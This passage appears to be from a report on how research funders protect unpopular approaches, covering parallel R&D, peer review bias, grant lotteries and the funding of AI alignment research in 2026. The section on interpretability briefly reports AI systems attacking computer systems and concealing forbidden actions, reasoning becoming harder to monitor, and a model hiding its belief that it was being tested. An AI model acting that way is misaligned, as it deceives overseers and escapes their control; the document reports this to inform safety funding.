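| 3 | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
| 4 | $96.5 million | 43.9 months | $140.4 million |

A second prototype is worth building even if delay costs nothing. It costs $10 million and saves an average of $12 million by raising the chance of finding a good design from 40% to 64%. If delay also costs money, three prototypes are best.

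Scherer notes that Nelson left out the option of trying designs one after another. If the Air Force builds a prototype, drops it if it is poor, and repeats this up to three times, the expected cost falls to $80.4 million but the expected time rises to 65.7 months. Including Nelson's price for delay, the total is $146.1 million, so building three at once is still better. Trying designs in turn is better when delay costs little or when developers can use what they learn from each failure in the next attempt.

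Nelson's result depends on prototypes being cheap compared with full development and informative enough to guide the choice. The summary of *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) recommends parallel projects when the advance sought is large, nobody knows which design is best, and prototypes cost little compared with the whole system. Independence also matters, because three prototypes that share a faulty engine are not worth much more than one.

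The best-known real case is the American atomic bomb project, which initially backed five ways of producing the material for a bomb. In May 1942 officials expected each to cost about $100 million. Scherer says the ranking of the methods by apparent promise changed several times between 1940 and 1943. Centrifuges were one of the two favourites in December 1941, but the builders could not get them to work and cancelled the plant in November 1942. Centrifuges later became the preferred method of low-income countries, but cancelling the plant was still reasonable for a project with a wartime deadline. A wartime government could also afford more duplication than most research funders can.

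### Learning from a small early stake

Nelson's prototypes suggest another reason to fund an approach that looks weak, which is to find out whether it really is. A small early stake works like an option because it lets the funder invest heavily later but limits the loss if the results are bad.

In the example of the 100 researchers, suppose there is a two-thirds chance that the second method can never work and a one-third chance that its ceiling is 0.9. The average ceiling is still 0.3, so if the split is decided once for all ten years, 63/37 is still best and the chance of success is still 68%.

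Now suppose that ten people try the second method for one year while the other 90 work on the leader, and that the trial shows whether the second method is useless or excellent. If it is useless, all 100 spend the other nine years on the leader and succeed about 60% of the time. If it is excellent, the best plan devotes about two-thirds of the total effort over the ten years to it and has a 93% chance of success. The average over the two cases is 71%. The trial uses 1% of the field's total effort and improves on the best fixed split by about three percentage points.

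The gain depends on how much the trial reveals. If its result is right only 80% of the time, the average chance of success is 69%, and most of the benefit disappears. Early trials of new methods are often less reliable than that. For example, the first word-recognition scores of Bourlard and Morgan's hybrid were misleading.

The problem is worse when an approach needs a minimum team size, because a trial with a smaller team will fail however good the method is. A sensible small trial is therefore the smallest one that could change the funder's mind. For neural networks in the late 1990s, a few more doctoral students would probably not have been enough, and ICSI's experiment with larger networks was closer to the right size.

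Scherer's calculations suggest that a few rounds of trials are enough. In one case, each trial has only a 1% chance of success and costs $1,000, and a success brings in $25,000 a year. If every trial has to run at once, the most profitable number is 108, which gives a 66% chance of at least one success. If the funder can wait for the results of a first round before paying for a second, the best plan allows for up to 174 trials and raises the chance to 83%. A second round increases profits substantially, while a third or fourth adds little. The saving comes from being able to stop after a success, since in this case researchers learn nothing from one trial that helps with the next.

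### Where the comparison with finance fails

Under financial portfolio theory, investors should hold assets that do not all fall together. This advice applies to research too, but much of the rest of the theory does not.

Cutting an approach's funding to zero is harder to reverse than cutting it to a small share, which is a reason to keep a working group even when the approach currently looks poor. An investor can sell shares and buy them back next year, but a research funder cannot easily rebuild a group that has closed, because its members will have taken other jobs and some of what they knew was never written down.

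Research funders also have a different goal from investors. Investors receive the sum of what their assets earn, so spreading money between equally good shares reduces risk without raising the expected return. Dasgupta and Maskin assume that society benefits only from the best of several competing research results. If a budget can support two independent projects that each have a 50% chance of success, at least one succeeds 75% of the time, so spreading the money raises the expected result. A research funder should also be more willing than an investor to take risks, since one great success makes up for several failures. The assumption is a little too strict for speech recognition, where combining a neural network with a GMM-HMM worked better than either alone, so a second success also had value.

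Finally, most investors are too small to affect how well a company does, whereas a research funder's money changes a method's chance of success. That change is not proportional to the amount spent. In the worked example, the first 20 people on the second method give it a 19% chance, and the next 20 add only seven percentage points. If the method needs a minimum team size, the first 20 might add nothing. An investor can estimate a share's prospects partly from its past returns, because those returns did not depend on how many shares the investor held. The neural groups' 1998 scores reflected how little money they had, so they were a poor guide to what the same method would have achieved with ten times as much.

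## Which ways of giving grants protect unpopular research?

A funder that wants to spend a fifth of its money on an unpopular approach still has to decide who gets it. Most science funders use peer review, in which other specialists score the proposals and the highest-scoring ones get grants. If most of those specialists use the leading approach, they may reject rival approaches before anyone has tested them.

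### Do reviewers mark down unusual work?

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) describes the best experiment on this question. The team ran the first stage of a real grant competition at an American medical school. This stage asked for research ideas on endocrine disease and drew 150 proposals. The team randomly assigned 15 proposals to each of 142 researchers at the school, who scored them from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written them. This produced 2,130 scores.

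They measured novelty by counting how many pairs of a proposal's subject keywords had never appeared together in the medical literature. Among the 689 scores for which they had full background on the applicants, the most novel proposals scored an estimated 2.7 points lower than the least novel ones on similar topics by similar applicants. That is a large gap, since the standard deviation of all the scores was 2.6. The penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth of proposals, and a little novelty raised scores.

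In the experiment, Boudreau and colleagues randomised who read each proposal and controlled for many other differences. They still could not rule out that very novel ideas really are worse on average, because nobody can randomise how novel a proposal is.

Studies of real funding decisions mostly agree with them. The European Research Council (ERC) opened in 2007 to support "high risk/high gain" work. Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2022), in *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research*, analysed 8,717 applications to it from 2007 to 2013. They classed applicants as highly novel if one of their recent papers was in the most novel 1% of its field, measured by how unusual a mix of journals it cited. The raw success rates showed no strong bias against these applicants. But among applicants with similar numbers of publications and highly cited papers, the highly novel ones were less likely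 to win a grant. The estimate implies that being highly novel would lower a 10% chance of a grant to about 7%. Ayoubi, Pezzoni and Visentin (2021), in *Does It Pay to Do Novel Science?*, studied a Swiss programme meant for breakthrough research and found that novel scientists applied more often but received lower ratings and fewer grants.

A larger American study complicates this. In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) studied grant renewals at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. NIH renewed 45% of the 103,164 grant periods in the study. The researchers measured risk in four ways, using the papers from the earlier grant period, and compared the riskiest tenth of grants with the safest tenth.

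| Measure of risk | Renewal rate of the riskiest tenth, compared with the safest |
|---|---|
| Later papers cite the work but ignore what it built on | 11.1 points lower |
| Wide gap between the most and least cited papers | 9.5 points lower |
| Researcher moved away from earlier topics | 6.9 points lower |
| Topics that no other funded researcher in the same area was studying | 4.0 points lower |

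Novelty, however, was associated with higher renewal rates, about as strongly as risk was with lower ones. This conflicts with the medical school experiment, possibly because reviewers at renewal see novel work that has already produced papers, whereas the medical school's reviewers saw only a plan. Azoulay and Greenblatt describe their results as correlations, and they had no data on applications that NIH had never funded.

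Research can also be unpopular without being novel. By 1998 people had been publishing on neural speech recognition for a decade, so a proposal for another hybrid would have scored low on most measures of novelty. The last row of the table comes closest to unpopular research, and its penalty is the smallest of the four.

### When reviewers are right to be wary

Novel research is more likely than ordinary research both to fail and to become a major success. In *Bias against novelty in science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016) followed about a million papers published in 2001 for 14 years. Highly novel papers had 40% higher odds of ending up among the most cited 1% in their field. If 1 in 100 ordinary papers reaches that level, about 1.4 in 100 highly novel papers do, so a reviewer who predicts that a novel project won't be a major success will nearly always be right.

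The same data show how a funder can be wary of novel research for a bad reason. Highly novel papers were less likely than others to be top cited in their first three years and pulled ahead only from the fourth year, while moderately novel papers took at least nine years to do so. Novel papers also did better in other fields than in their own. A panel of specialists from one field who looked at two or three years of citations would therefore underrate them.

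Reviewers can also be more critical because they know more. In the medical school experiment, reviewers whose own work was closest to a proposal scored it about one point lower than the most distant reviewers did. Reviewers were assigned at random, so their closeness to the proposal caused the lower scores. Boudreau and colleagues think close experts notice more flaws, and some of their evidence suggests that close experts were better at telling the strongest proposals apart. Replacing them with outsiders might therefore help an unusual proposal because the outsiders miss its flaws.

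Azoulay and Greenblatt take seriously the idea that society should hold risky projects to a higher standard. They suspect that NIH's standard is too high, partly because patents cited papers from the riskier renewed grants more often than papers from the safer ones. We would expect this if NIH renewed only the very best risky projects. But a funder can't tell from the average quality of the renewed ones how good the next-ranked risky project would have been.

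### Funding people for long terms

Funders can protect unpopular research by choosing a researcher instead of a project and promising support for long enough that the researcher can continue after a failure. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large American charity, appoints investigators for about five years and usually renews them at least once. Investigators can change direction at any time. At the first review they submit only their five best papers, and anyone who loses the appointment gets two more years of funding while looking for other support. An ordinary NIH grant lasts three to five years, pays for a specified project and is hard to renew after a failure.

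*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared 73 Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers and were mostly funded by NIH grants. The study gave more weight to prize winners who resembled the HHMI investigators in field, funding and earlier papers. It estimated that HHMI's support raised a scientist's output of papers by 39% and the number among the most cited 1% by 96%. HHMI investigators also published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment. The increase in both hits and flops suggests that they were taking more risks. When HHMI investigators also applied for NIH grants, reviewers gave their applications worse scores than those of the prize winners.

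The comparison is careful, but it cannot show that long-term funding caused the difference. HHMI chooses people it expects to do brilliant work, and the study had no data on those it narrowly rejected. HHMI also gives its investigators generous budgets, prestige and detailed advice, any of which might have improved their work. The blog Nintil calls the effect "perhaps too good to be true" and doubts that a scheme for a narrow elite could work for most scientists.

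The ERC results are a further reason for doubt. ERC grants last five years and average €2 million, yet Veugelers and colleagues found that winning one had no significant overall effect on whether a researcher went on to publish highly novel work. Young winners published more of it than young finalists who lost, but partly because the losers cut back, perhaps having concluded that risk-taking is not rewarded. A long grant may not be enough to protect unpopular research if the holder expects an ordinary panel to judge the next application.

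Azoulay and Greenblatt cite a survey of scientists funded by Fast Grants, a rapid funding scheme, in which 78% said they would change their research programme significantly if funders did not constrain them. Some researchers ignore the constraints. In 1980 NIH's reviewers told the geneticist Mario Capecchi to drop one of his three proposed projects, a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. He spent most of the grant on it. Four years later the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice", and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the work. Capecchi could get the grant with his two safer projects, but a researcher whose whole approach is out of fashion may not have any.

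HHMI's method has the same limitation. Its judges look for an independent "big hit" and treat NIH grants as a good sign. A scientist working on an approach that the field already underfunds will struggle to get either. Long terms protect people only once they have been chosen, so a funder that wants to help an unpopular approach must also choose people differently.

### Programme managers with discretion

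Some funders let a programme manager overrule reviewers, including DARPA and its counterpart for energy technology, the Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy (ARPA-E). The manager can support a proposal that divides the reviewers, or deliberately fund two competing approaches. A panel that scores proposals one at a time will fund competing approaches only by chance.

Goldstein and Kearney's 2024 study of ARPA-E is the most direct evidence. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Haining Wang, 2026) summarises its findings: programme directors favoured proposals that reviewers disagreed about or called creative, and the resulting projects did not perform significantly worse in the short term. This shows that the directors used their freedom as intended, but not that they chose better projects than a panel would have, because no panel chose a comparable set. Short-term performance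 is also weak evidence about research that needs ten years to succeed.

Managers can also be timid. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) once ran a scheme called SGER for risky exploratory work, in which programme officers awarded grants without outside reviewers. According to Veugelers and colleagues, an evaluation by Wagner and Alexander found that the officers routinely spent only a small part of the money available, even though several of the projects had transformed their fields. Officers have good reason to hold back when others can see their failures but not the opportunities they missed.

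DARPA's case history in speech recognition gives mixed evidence on whether managers' discretion protects unpopular research. In the 1970s, its managers cancelled the second half of a programme that had met its targets, but in 2002 its managers funded the "Novel Approaches" work on neural features. Under discretionary funding, an unpopular approach depends on a few people and may lose support when they change jobs.

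*NSF Just Gutted Its Peer Review Process* (Cummings, 2026) reports that since February NSF has let some proposals go forward with one outside review, instead of at least three, and has given its programme officers more authority. Comparing grants from before and after these changes may soon provide better evidence on how to protect unpopular research, though other changes at the agency in the same period could confuse the results.

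### Partial lotteries

In a partial lottery, reviewers remove the weak proposals and the funder then draws winners at random from the rest. Some versions fund the best proposals outright and draw only among those near the cut-off. New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a partial lottery for one of its schemes, and its applicants favour the method by about two to one.

Lotteries make sense because panels cannot reliably rank proposals of similar quality. Haining Wang describes an Australian analysis in which Graves and colleagues simulated assigning different reviewers to the same applications. Of the 620 proposals that had won grants, 59% would have lost with some sets of reviewers. The problem may be getting worse as applicants use AI to write proposals. *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery*, a 2026 preprint, describes a European fellowship scheme in which the share of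 proposals scoring below the quality threshold of 70% fell from about 20% to about 5%. The fall coincided with the spread of language models, but this does not prove that they caused it. Whatever the cause, panels have less basis for choosing between proposals when scores are bunched together.

Suppose a funder has 100 proposals and can pay for 20. It could fund the top ten and choose the other ten by lottery from the next 30. The proposal ranked 35th would have a one-in-three chance instead of none, but the one ranked 60th would still have no chance. If reviewers take two or three points off the most novel proposals, as the medical school experiment suggests, many of those will rank too low to enter the lottery. A lottery therefore corrects for luck in the ranking much better than for a prejudice that reviewers share. Letting more proposals into the lottery would help with prejudice, but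 it would also let in more bad ones.

The published evidence on grant lotteries is mostly about how unreliable the rankings are and what applicants think of a draw. It doesn't show that lotteries have produced more unusual research or better results. Lotteries do make such effects much easier to test, because the draw creates two groups that differ only by chance. A funder that followed both winners and losers could measure what its grants achieve, which the HHMI study could only estimate.

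### One reviewer's vote

A "golden ticket" lets one reviewer guarantee funding for a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. Villum Fonden, a Danish foundation, has given each reviewer in one of its programmes a golden ticket since 2017, and NSF proposes trials in its 2027 budget request. Reviewers would have plenty of chances to use them. In Swiss data that Haining Wang examined, 53 of 239 unfunded proposals had received a vote above the funding line from at least one reviewer.

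If one proposal gets scores of 9, 4 and 4 from its three reviewers and another gets 6, 6 and 5, their averages are the same, but only the first has a champion. The case for golden tickets assumes that the champion knows something that the average score doesn't reflect.

Haining Wang tested this on 10,625 papers that a large machine learning conference rejected between 2017 and 2024, because the conference publishes every reviewer's score. Wang worked out which of these papers each rule would have added if the conference had accepted 10% more papers, and measured how often other researchers cited them over the next two years. The results are in percentile points relative to a random draw from the rejected papers.

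| Rule for rescuing papers | Gain over a random draw | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average score | 6.6 | 4.1 to 8.7 |
| Highest single score | 5.6 | 3.6 to 8.5 |
| Most disagreement in either direction | 1.9 | −0.3 to 4.3 |
| One unusually enthusiastic reviewer | −1.1 | −3.6 to 1.0 |

Having a champion made no difference after accounting for the average score. Haining Wang also matched 698 pairs of papers with the same average, where only one paper in each pair had an individual score high enough for acceptance, and found almost no difference. The highest average did best, which suggests that reviewers' combined judgement is useful even among papers they rejected.

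This is a serious problem for golden tickets, but the test has weaknesses. It counts citations over two years, or three in a second version, and Wang, Veugelers and Stephan found that novel papers are at a disadvantage in those years. It also measures average success, while the hope for golden tickets rests on a few exceptional results. And reviewers can give any number of high scores, while a reviewer with one ticket has to choose carefully. In the published study of Villum's programme, Bloch and colleagues interviewed and surveyed grant holders about risk, so it can't show whether reviewers with real tickets choose better projects.

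It is also unclear how often champions favour unusual work. In the medical school experiment, reviewers disagreed no more about highly novel proposals than about others. They mostly agreed in giving the novel proposals lower scores, which leaves nobody to use a golden ticket on them. Golden tickets would help an approach that has a few supporters on the panel, so a funder that uses the tickets has to appoint such supporters.

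### Many grantmakers, or several funders

In regranting, a funder divides some of its money among several people and lets each make grants without the others' consent. The main argument for it is that an unpopular proposal is more likely to win over one person than a majority. Suppose each of five people independently has a 10% chance of liking a proposal. A panel that needs three of them to agree will fund it less than 1% of the time, but if any one of them can fund it alone, the chance is 41%.

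The same arithmetic makes bad proposals more likely to be funded. If each person has a 5% chance of backing a hopeless project, there is a 23% chance that at least one of the five will fund it, compared with about 0.1% for the panel. Regranting also gives each person a smaller budget. If five people have $1 million each, none of them can fund a $2 million project alone, and the most useful neural speech experiment of the 1990s needed purpose-built machines. Grantmakers who choose alone may also favour their friends, with no colleague to object.

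The gain depends on the grantmakers judging independently. If all five learned the field from the same people and always agree, the chance that any of them funds the proposal falls back to 10%. The evidence above doesn't measure how independent regrantors are or how their choices compare with a panel's, so the case for regranting remains largely theoretical.

Several separate funders can offer the same protection with larger budgets. Speech recognition is an encouraging example. IBM supported statistical methods when DARPA was hardly funding the field, and the European Union funded hybrids when GMM-HMMs were winning the American tests. But there is no comparison case to show what would have happened with only one funder.

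Other evidence suggests that funders with different missions can favour much the same research. The ERC and the Swiss programme both set out to support unusual research, but both were less likely to fund novel applicants. Veugelers and colleagues also cite a French programme for new research areas, where novel researchers were more likely to apply but no more likely to win. Azoulay and Greenblatt found a penalty for risk across NIH's many institutes, which have separate budgets but similar review panels, though the penalty's size and form varied. An approach that one panel dislikes will probably do badly with the next if both draw on the same specialists and measures of success. IBM was a useful second funder because its motives were so different from DARPA's.

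Special schemes for risky work can also be too small to matter. In a paper for Brookings (2023), Stephan and Franzoni write that NIH's high-risk programmes make up only a fraction of its funding. They add that researchers often use NIH's small exploratory grants to prepare an ordinary application, which encourages them to seek safe results quickly.

Almost none of these methods has been tested in a randomised trial. Azoulay, also writing for Brookings (2023), proposed four such trials of NIH's review process. Until funders run trials like these, they have to choose between methods using evidence of very uneven quality.

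| Method | Fault it corrects | Strength of evidence | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term funding of people | Researchers avoid risk because one failure could end their support | Moderate: careful comparisons, not randomised, with conflicting results from HHMI and the ERC | Money goes to people who are already successful |
| Programme managers with discretion | Panels reject proposals that divide them | Weak: descriptive evidence from ARPA-E, NSF and DARPA | One person's taste or caution decides, and that person may leave |
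| Partial lottery | Panels rank close proposals by luck | Good on unreliable rankings, very weak on better research | Unpopular proposals may never reach the draw |
| One reviewer's vote | An average hides a well-informed supporter | Weak: interviews with grant holders, and an unfavourable test on conference papers | The supporter is simply wrong |
| Regranting | A proposal needs a majority to like it | Theoretical | More bad projects, favouritism, and grants too small to test an approach |
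| Several funders | One funder's mistake can starve a whole approach | Descriptive: individual histories | Funders share the same reviewers and the same taste |

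## How is alignment research funded and judged, and what is neglected?

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, distributes most of the money for alignment research outside the AI companies. Its main donors are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and building up the field. The organisation expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, and in August alone it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025.

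### Who pays and who decides

The amounts in the table come from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), updated on 1 November. Manifund, itself a small funder, describes many of the figures as best guesses. The figures cover all of AI safety, including security, policy and training programmes as well as alignment research.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
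| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Staff, who find most recipients themselves |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | A small staff team |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Staff, who mostly advise large donors |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Staff, who find most recipients themselves |
| Astralis Foundation | Not published | $100 million | Staff, who take no unsolicited requests |
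| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35 million | $64 million | Two donors, advised by 12 part-time recommenders |
| Lightcone Commons | None | $45 million | Several donors, advised by 15 part-time evaluators |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million | $40 million | About one full-time person |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Staff, through calls for proposals |
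| Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), now the Transformative AI Fund | $1.2 million | $4 million | One full-time head with part-time advisers |
| BlueDot Impact, GTR AI Safety Fund and Manifund | $6 million | $29 million | Staff, or individual regrantors |

Coefficient Giving supplied about 72% of the 2025 total. If all the forecasts for 2026 come true, its share will fall to 54%, even though its spending will more than double. Economists often express concentration as the number of equal-sized funders that would produce it, which is 1/Σs², where s is each funder's share. That number was about 1.8 in 2025 and would be about 3.0 in 2026.

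The evidence for the second-largest forecast is weak. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, said in June 2026 that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience. By November it had not published a list of the grants, and AI safety researchers had no way to apply for them.

The funders are also less separate than the table suggests. Moskovitz provided $29 million of the $63 million in SFF's 2026 main round, and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn provided the other $34 million. Both also back Lightcone Commons. The research nonprofit FAR.AI says its 2025 funding came from "a diverse group of leading organizations" in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), but three of the five principal supporters it names are Coefficient Giving, SFF and Schmidt Sciences.

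At Coefficient Giving, a typical grant needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Twelve days after the first conversation about an institute to interest top mathematicians in AI safety, the organisation approved $10 million for it. This process makes it easy for one convinced grantmaker to support an unusual idea, but if none of the organisation's grantmakers are convinced, the idea loses access to more than half of the field's grant money.

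SFF and Lightcone Commons spread decisions more widely. Besides its recommenders, SFF has about 40 people who can each make quick grants from a budget of $400,000 to $500,000. The head of the company that runs SFF's process admitted that some applications in its troubled 2026 round never went forward even though evaluators had recommended them. Lightcone Commons, announced in July 2026, uses a similar process and aims to hold a round every month.

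The LTFF used to make 100 to 200 small grants a year, totalling $5 million to $6 million, many of them to individuals. It made only 20 in 2025 and closed in August 2026. Its outgoing managers partly blamed institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and policy work. Other funders have taken over some of this role. BlueDot, a training organisation, had made 1,276 grants averaging about $7,000 by November, nearly all of them in 2026. But funding has shifted towards very large grants. The LTFF gave away about $35 million in nine years, while in July 2026 Coefficient Giving announced a single $160 million grant to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment theory and experiments.

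Governments mostly fund alignment research through open competitions. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million, and UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first grants and a new total of £27 million. The backers include Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic, Microsoft, CIFAR, the Canadian institute that supported neural network research before 2009, and OpenAI, which gave £5.6 million. UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about 7%.

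Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, gave $10 million to 27 projects in 2025 and funded another 21 in early 2026. It ran three more calls for AI safety proposals that year but had announced no winners by November, when two of the three decisions were overdue.

These totals exclude spending on alignment teams inside AI companies. Those teams' budgets are probably large, and Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes an "enormous difference in capital" between the nonprofits and the leading companies. Companies can also give their researchers access to unreleased models, and that access is hard to price.

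### Money from Anthropic's share sale

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, and its staff and founders have promised to give away much of their wealth. The news site TechCrunch valued the company's charitable fund, its employees' pledges and the company's matching gifts together at $156 billion. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, puts the total at about $144 billion using the same calculation and the lower share price of 23 November. The seven founders have separately promised 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price, but the company's filing describes those pledges as not legally binding.

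If 1% of the $144 billion went to alignment research, the field would receive $1.4 billion, more than Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. Little of the money can arrive soon, because many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027 (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). Nobody yet knows which causes they will choose, and Anthropic has given no timetable for its own fund. The gifts that Canelakes lists so far went to Bay Area charities, research on jobs, fellowships at nonprofits and a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, and none was for alignment research.

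Coefficient Giving says it is expanding partly so that organisations will be ready for this money. The new donors could make the field less dependent on one funder, but they would also bring a conflict of interest, because much of their wealth would depend on the value of an AI company. Astralis already refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. By default, Coefficient Giving donates any stake it acquires in an AI company to a malaria charity.

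### What the money buys

Figures by research area are much rougher than figures by funder. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and about 500 on policy and other non-technical work. Interpretability and the safety of language models were among the largest technical areas. The count depends on guesses about each organisation's headcount and on how groups that do several kinds of work are labelled. It also predates the rapid growth of 2026.

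The research group Rethink Priorities commissioned Michael Dickens to look for neglected work across the field. Dickens concluded that advocacy for AI regulation was much more neglected than technical research. The study's summary puts funding for turning safety ideas into policy at less than a tenth of the funding for research, and Dickens cites a LinkedIn count that found three governance researchers for every advocate. But Dickens made no serious attempt to measure the funding amounts, and left out neglected technical research, partly because many grantmakers were already looking for it.

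Coefficient Giving's largest recent grants give some idea of its technical priorities. Besides the $160 million for Resolution, it approved more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research. Redwood is best known for work on control, which means keeping an AI system from doing serious harm even if it is misaligned. Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress, received $68 million over three years.

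These priorities can change quickly. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) recounts how four people used its regranting scheme in August 2023 to give $143,000 to Timaeus, a new research group that later merged with Resolution. The example shows that work can go from a few small backers to the largest grant in the field within three years, but it does not show how often such grants succeed, because Manifund chose it to raise money.

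### Underfunded, unpopular and abandoned work

People use "neglected" for several situations that call for different responses from a funder. Work is underfunded if more money would buy enough useful research to be worth the cost. Popular work can be underfunded too. UK AISI turned down 41 shortlisted proposals, and if most of them were good, even the topics its reviewers liked were short of money.

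Work that is unpopular among researchers may still have reliable funding, as hybrid speech recognisers did when the European Union paid for them. More money may achieve little if too few people are willing to do the work.

When advocates of an approach abandon it, their departure is stronger evidence against it than an outsider's dislike, because they know its problems better than anyone and usually have a career invested in it. This is true if they left because the approach doesn't work, but if they left because there isn't enough time, their decision may have more to do with the deadline.

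### Interpretability teams change course

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a neural network. Anthropic's team spent years trying to fully explain a network by dividing it into understandable parts and describing how they combine to produce its behaviour. Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

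One reason is that the complete account has proved difficult. Another is that reading what a model writes while it reasons may soon reveal less. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" at the time.

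The team has also found a method that seems to work sooner. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses two copies of a language model. One copy describes in words the numbers that represent the model's internal state at some point. The other is trained to reconstruct the numbers from that description alone. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the internal state.

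Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, researchers using this method found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The training does not directly reward descriptions for being true, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. Lindsey says such tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains the team's move from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems with more immediate uses. So two important groups turned away from the same goal within about a year.

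Some researchers think the goal has recently become more reachable. Many in the field had given up on studying single neurons, the units of a network, because a neuron often seemed to respond to several unrelated things. In a famous example, a neuron in an image-recognition network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with too few neurons to give each concept its own uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore trained second networks to separate the concepts, and studied those instead.

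Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the field misread the evidence. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of an older image network were easy to interpret. In a version with ordinary design improvements but the same size and training data, 99% to 100% were. For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata's group counted each neuron's positive and negative sides separately. It estimates that about 90% of the sides it examined have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7% of neurons, even by its most generous measure.

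The essay is partly an admission of error, since Cammarata helped find the circuit that first persuaded many people of superposition. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. Cammarata works for Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, and wrote a companion paper with four colleagues there. That paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that neurons can be described concisely and their behaviour predicted.

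Some support comes from Anthropic itself. Ten days before Lindsey's announcement, Shone and Dunlap (2026) reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that a neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Facts were still spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

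This work weakens one of the reasons people gave for moving away from neurons. They were slow to retest that reason, just as speech researchers were slow to retest their belief that a network could not handle thousands of outputs. Knowing what each neuron does is still not a complete explanation of a network, because it does not show how billions of connections combine the neurons.

The approach is out of favour with some leading teams, but it is not obviously short of money. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI discussed buying or working with Goodfire, and Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's research. So a funder should ask which parts companies will not pay for before treating all of the work as neglected.

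### MIRI turns to policy

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), founded in 2000, was one of the first organisations to study alignment, mostly through the mathematics of idealised decision-makers. It has stepped back from technical research twice, for different reasons. In December 2020 it announced that the main research programme it had begun in 2017 had largely failed, and that its leaders no longer had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort.

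In January 2024 MIRI made policy its first priority, public communication its second and research its third. It now thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI more capable than humans. It continued some technical work, but its team working on the foundations of rational agency left later that year.

The 2020 decision is evidence against one research programme, since the people who gave up on it had designed it. The 2024 decision depends much more on a forecast. Someone who expects more time or faster research than MIRI does could accept everything it said about how hard alignment is and still fund theory.

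Resolution shares much of MIRI's worry that time is short. It thinks superintelligence could arrive in the next few years, but it also thinks the newest AI systems can speed up theoretical research enough to matter. Its grant pays for researchers and computing, with $108 million guaranteed and another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. The two organisations disagree largely about whether AI can do useful alignment theory before it becomes dangerous, and Resolution's first few years should provide some evidence.

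That grant doesn't mean every kind of theory now has money. MIRI researchers helped introduce the study of corrigibility, which is about how to build an AI system that lets people correct it or switch it off. A small fund for the subject received more than 100 applications for its first round in 2026 and gave $132,000 to eight of them. Resolution's grant is about 1,200 times as large. Many of the rejected applications may have been weak, so this does not prove that corrigibility is underfunded, but a funder could find out with little effort by reading them.

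### AE Studio's neglected approaches

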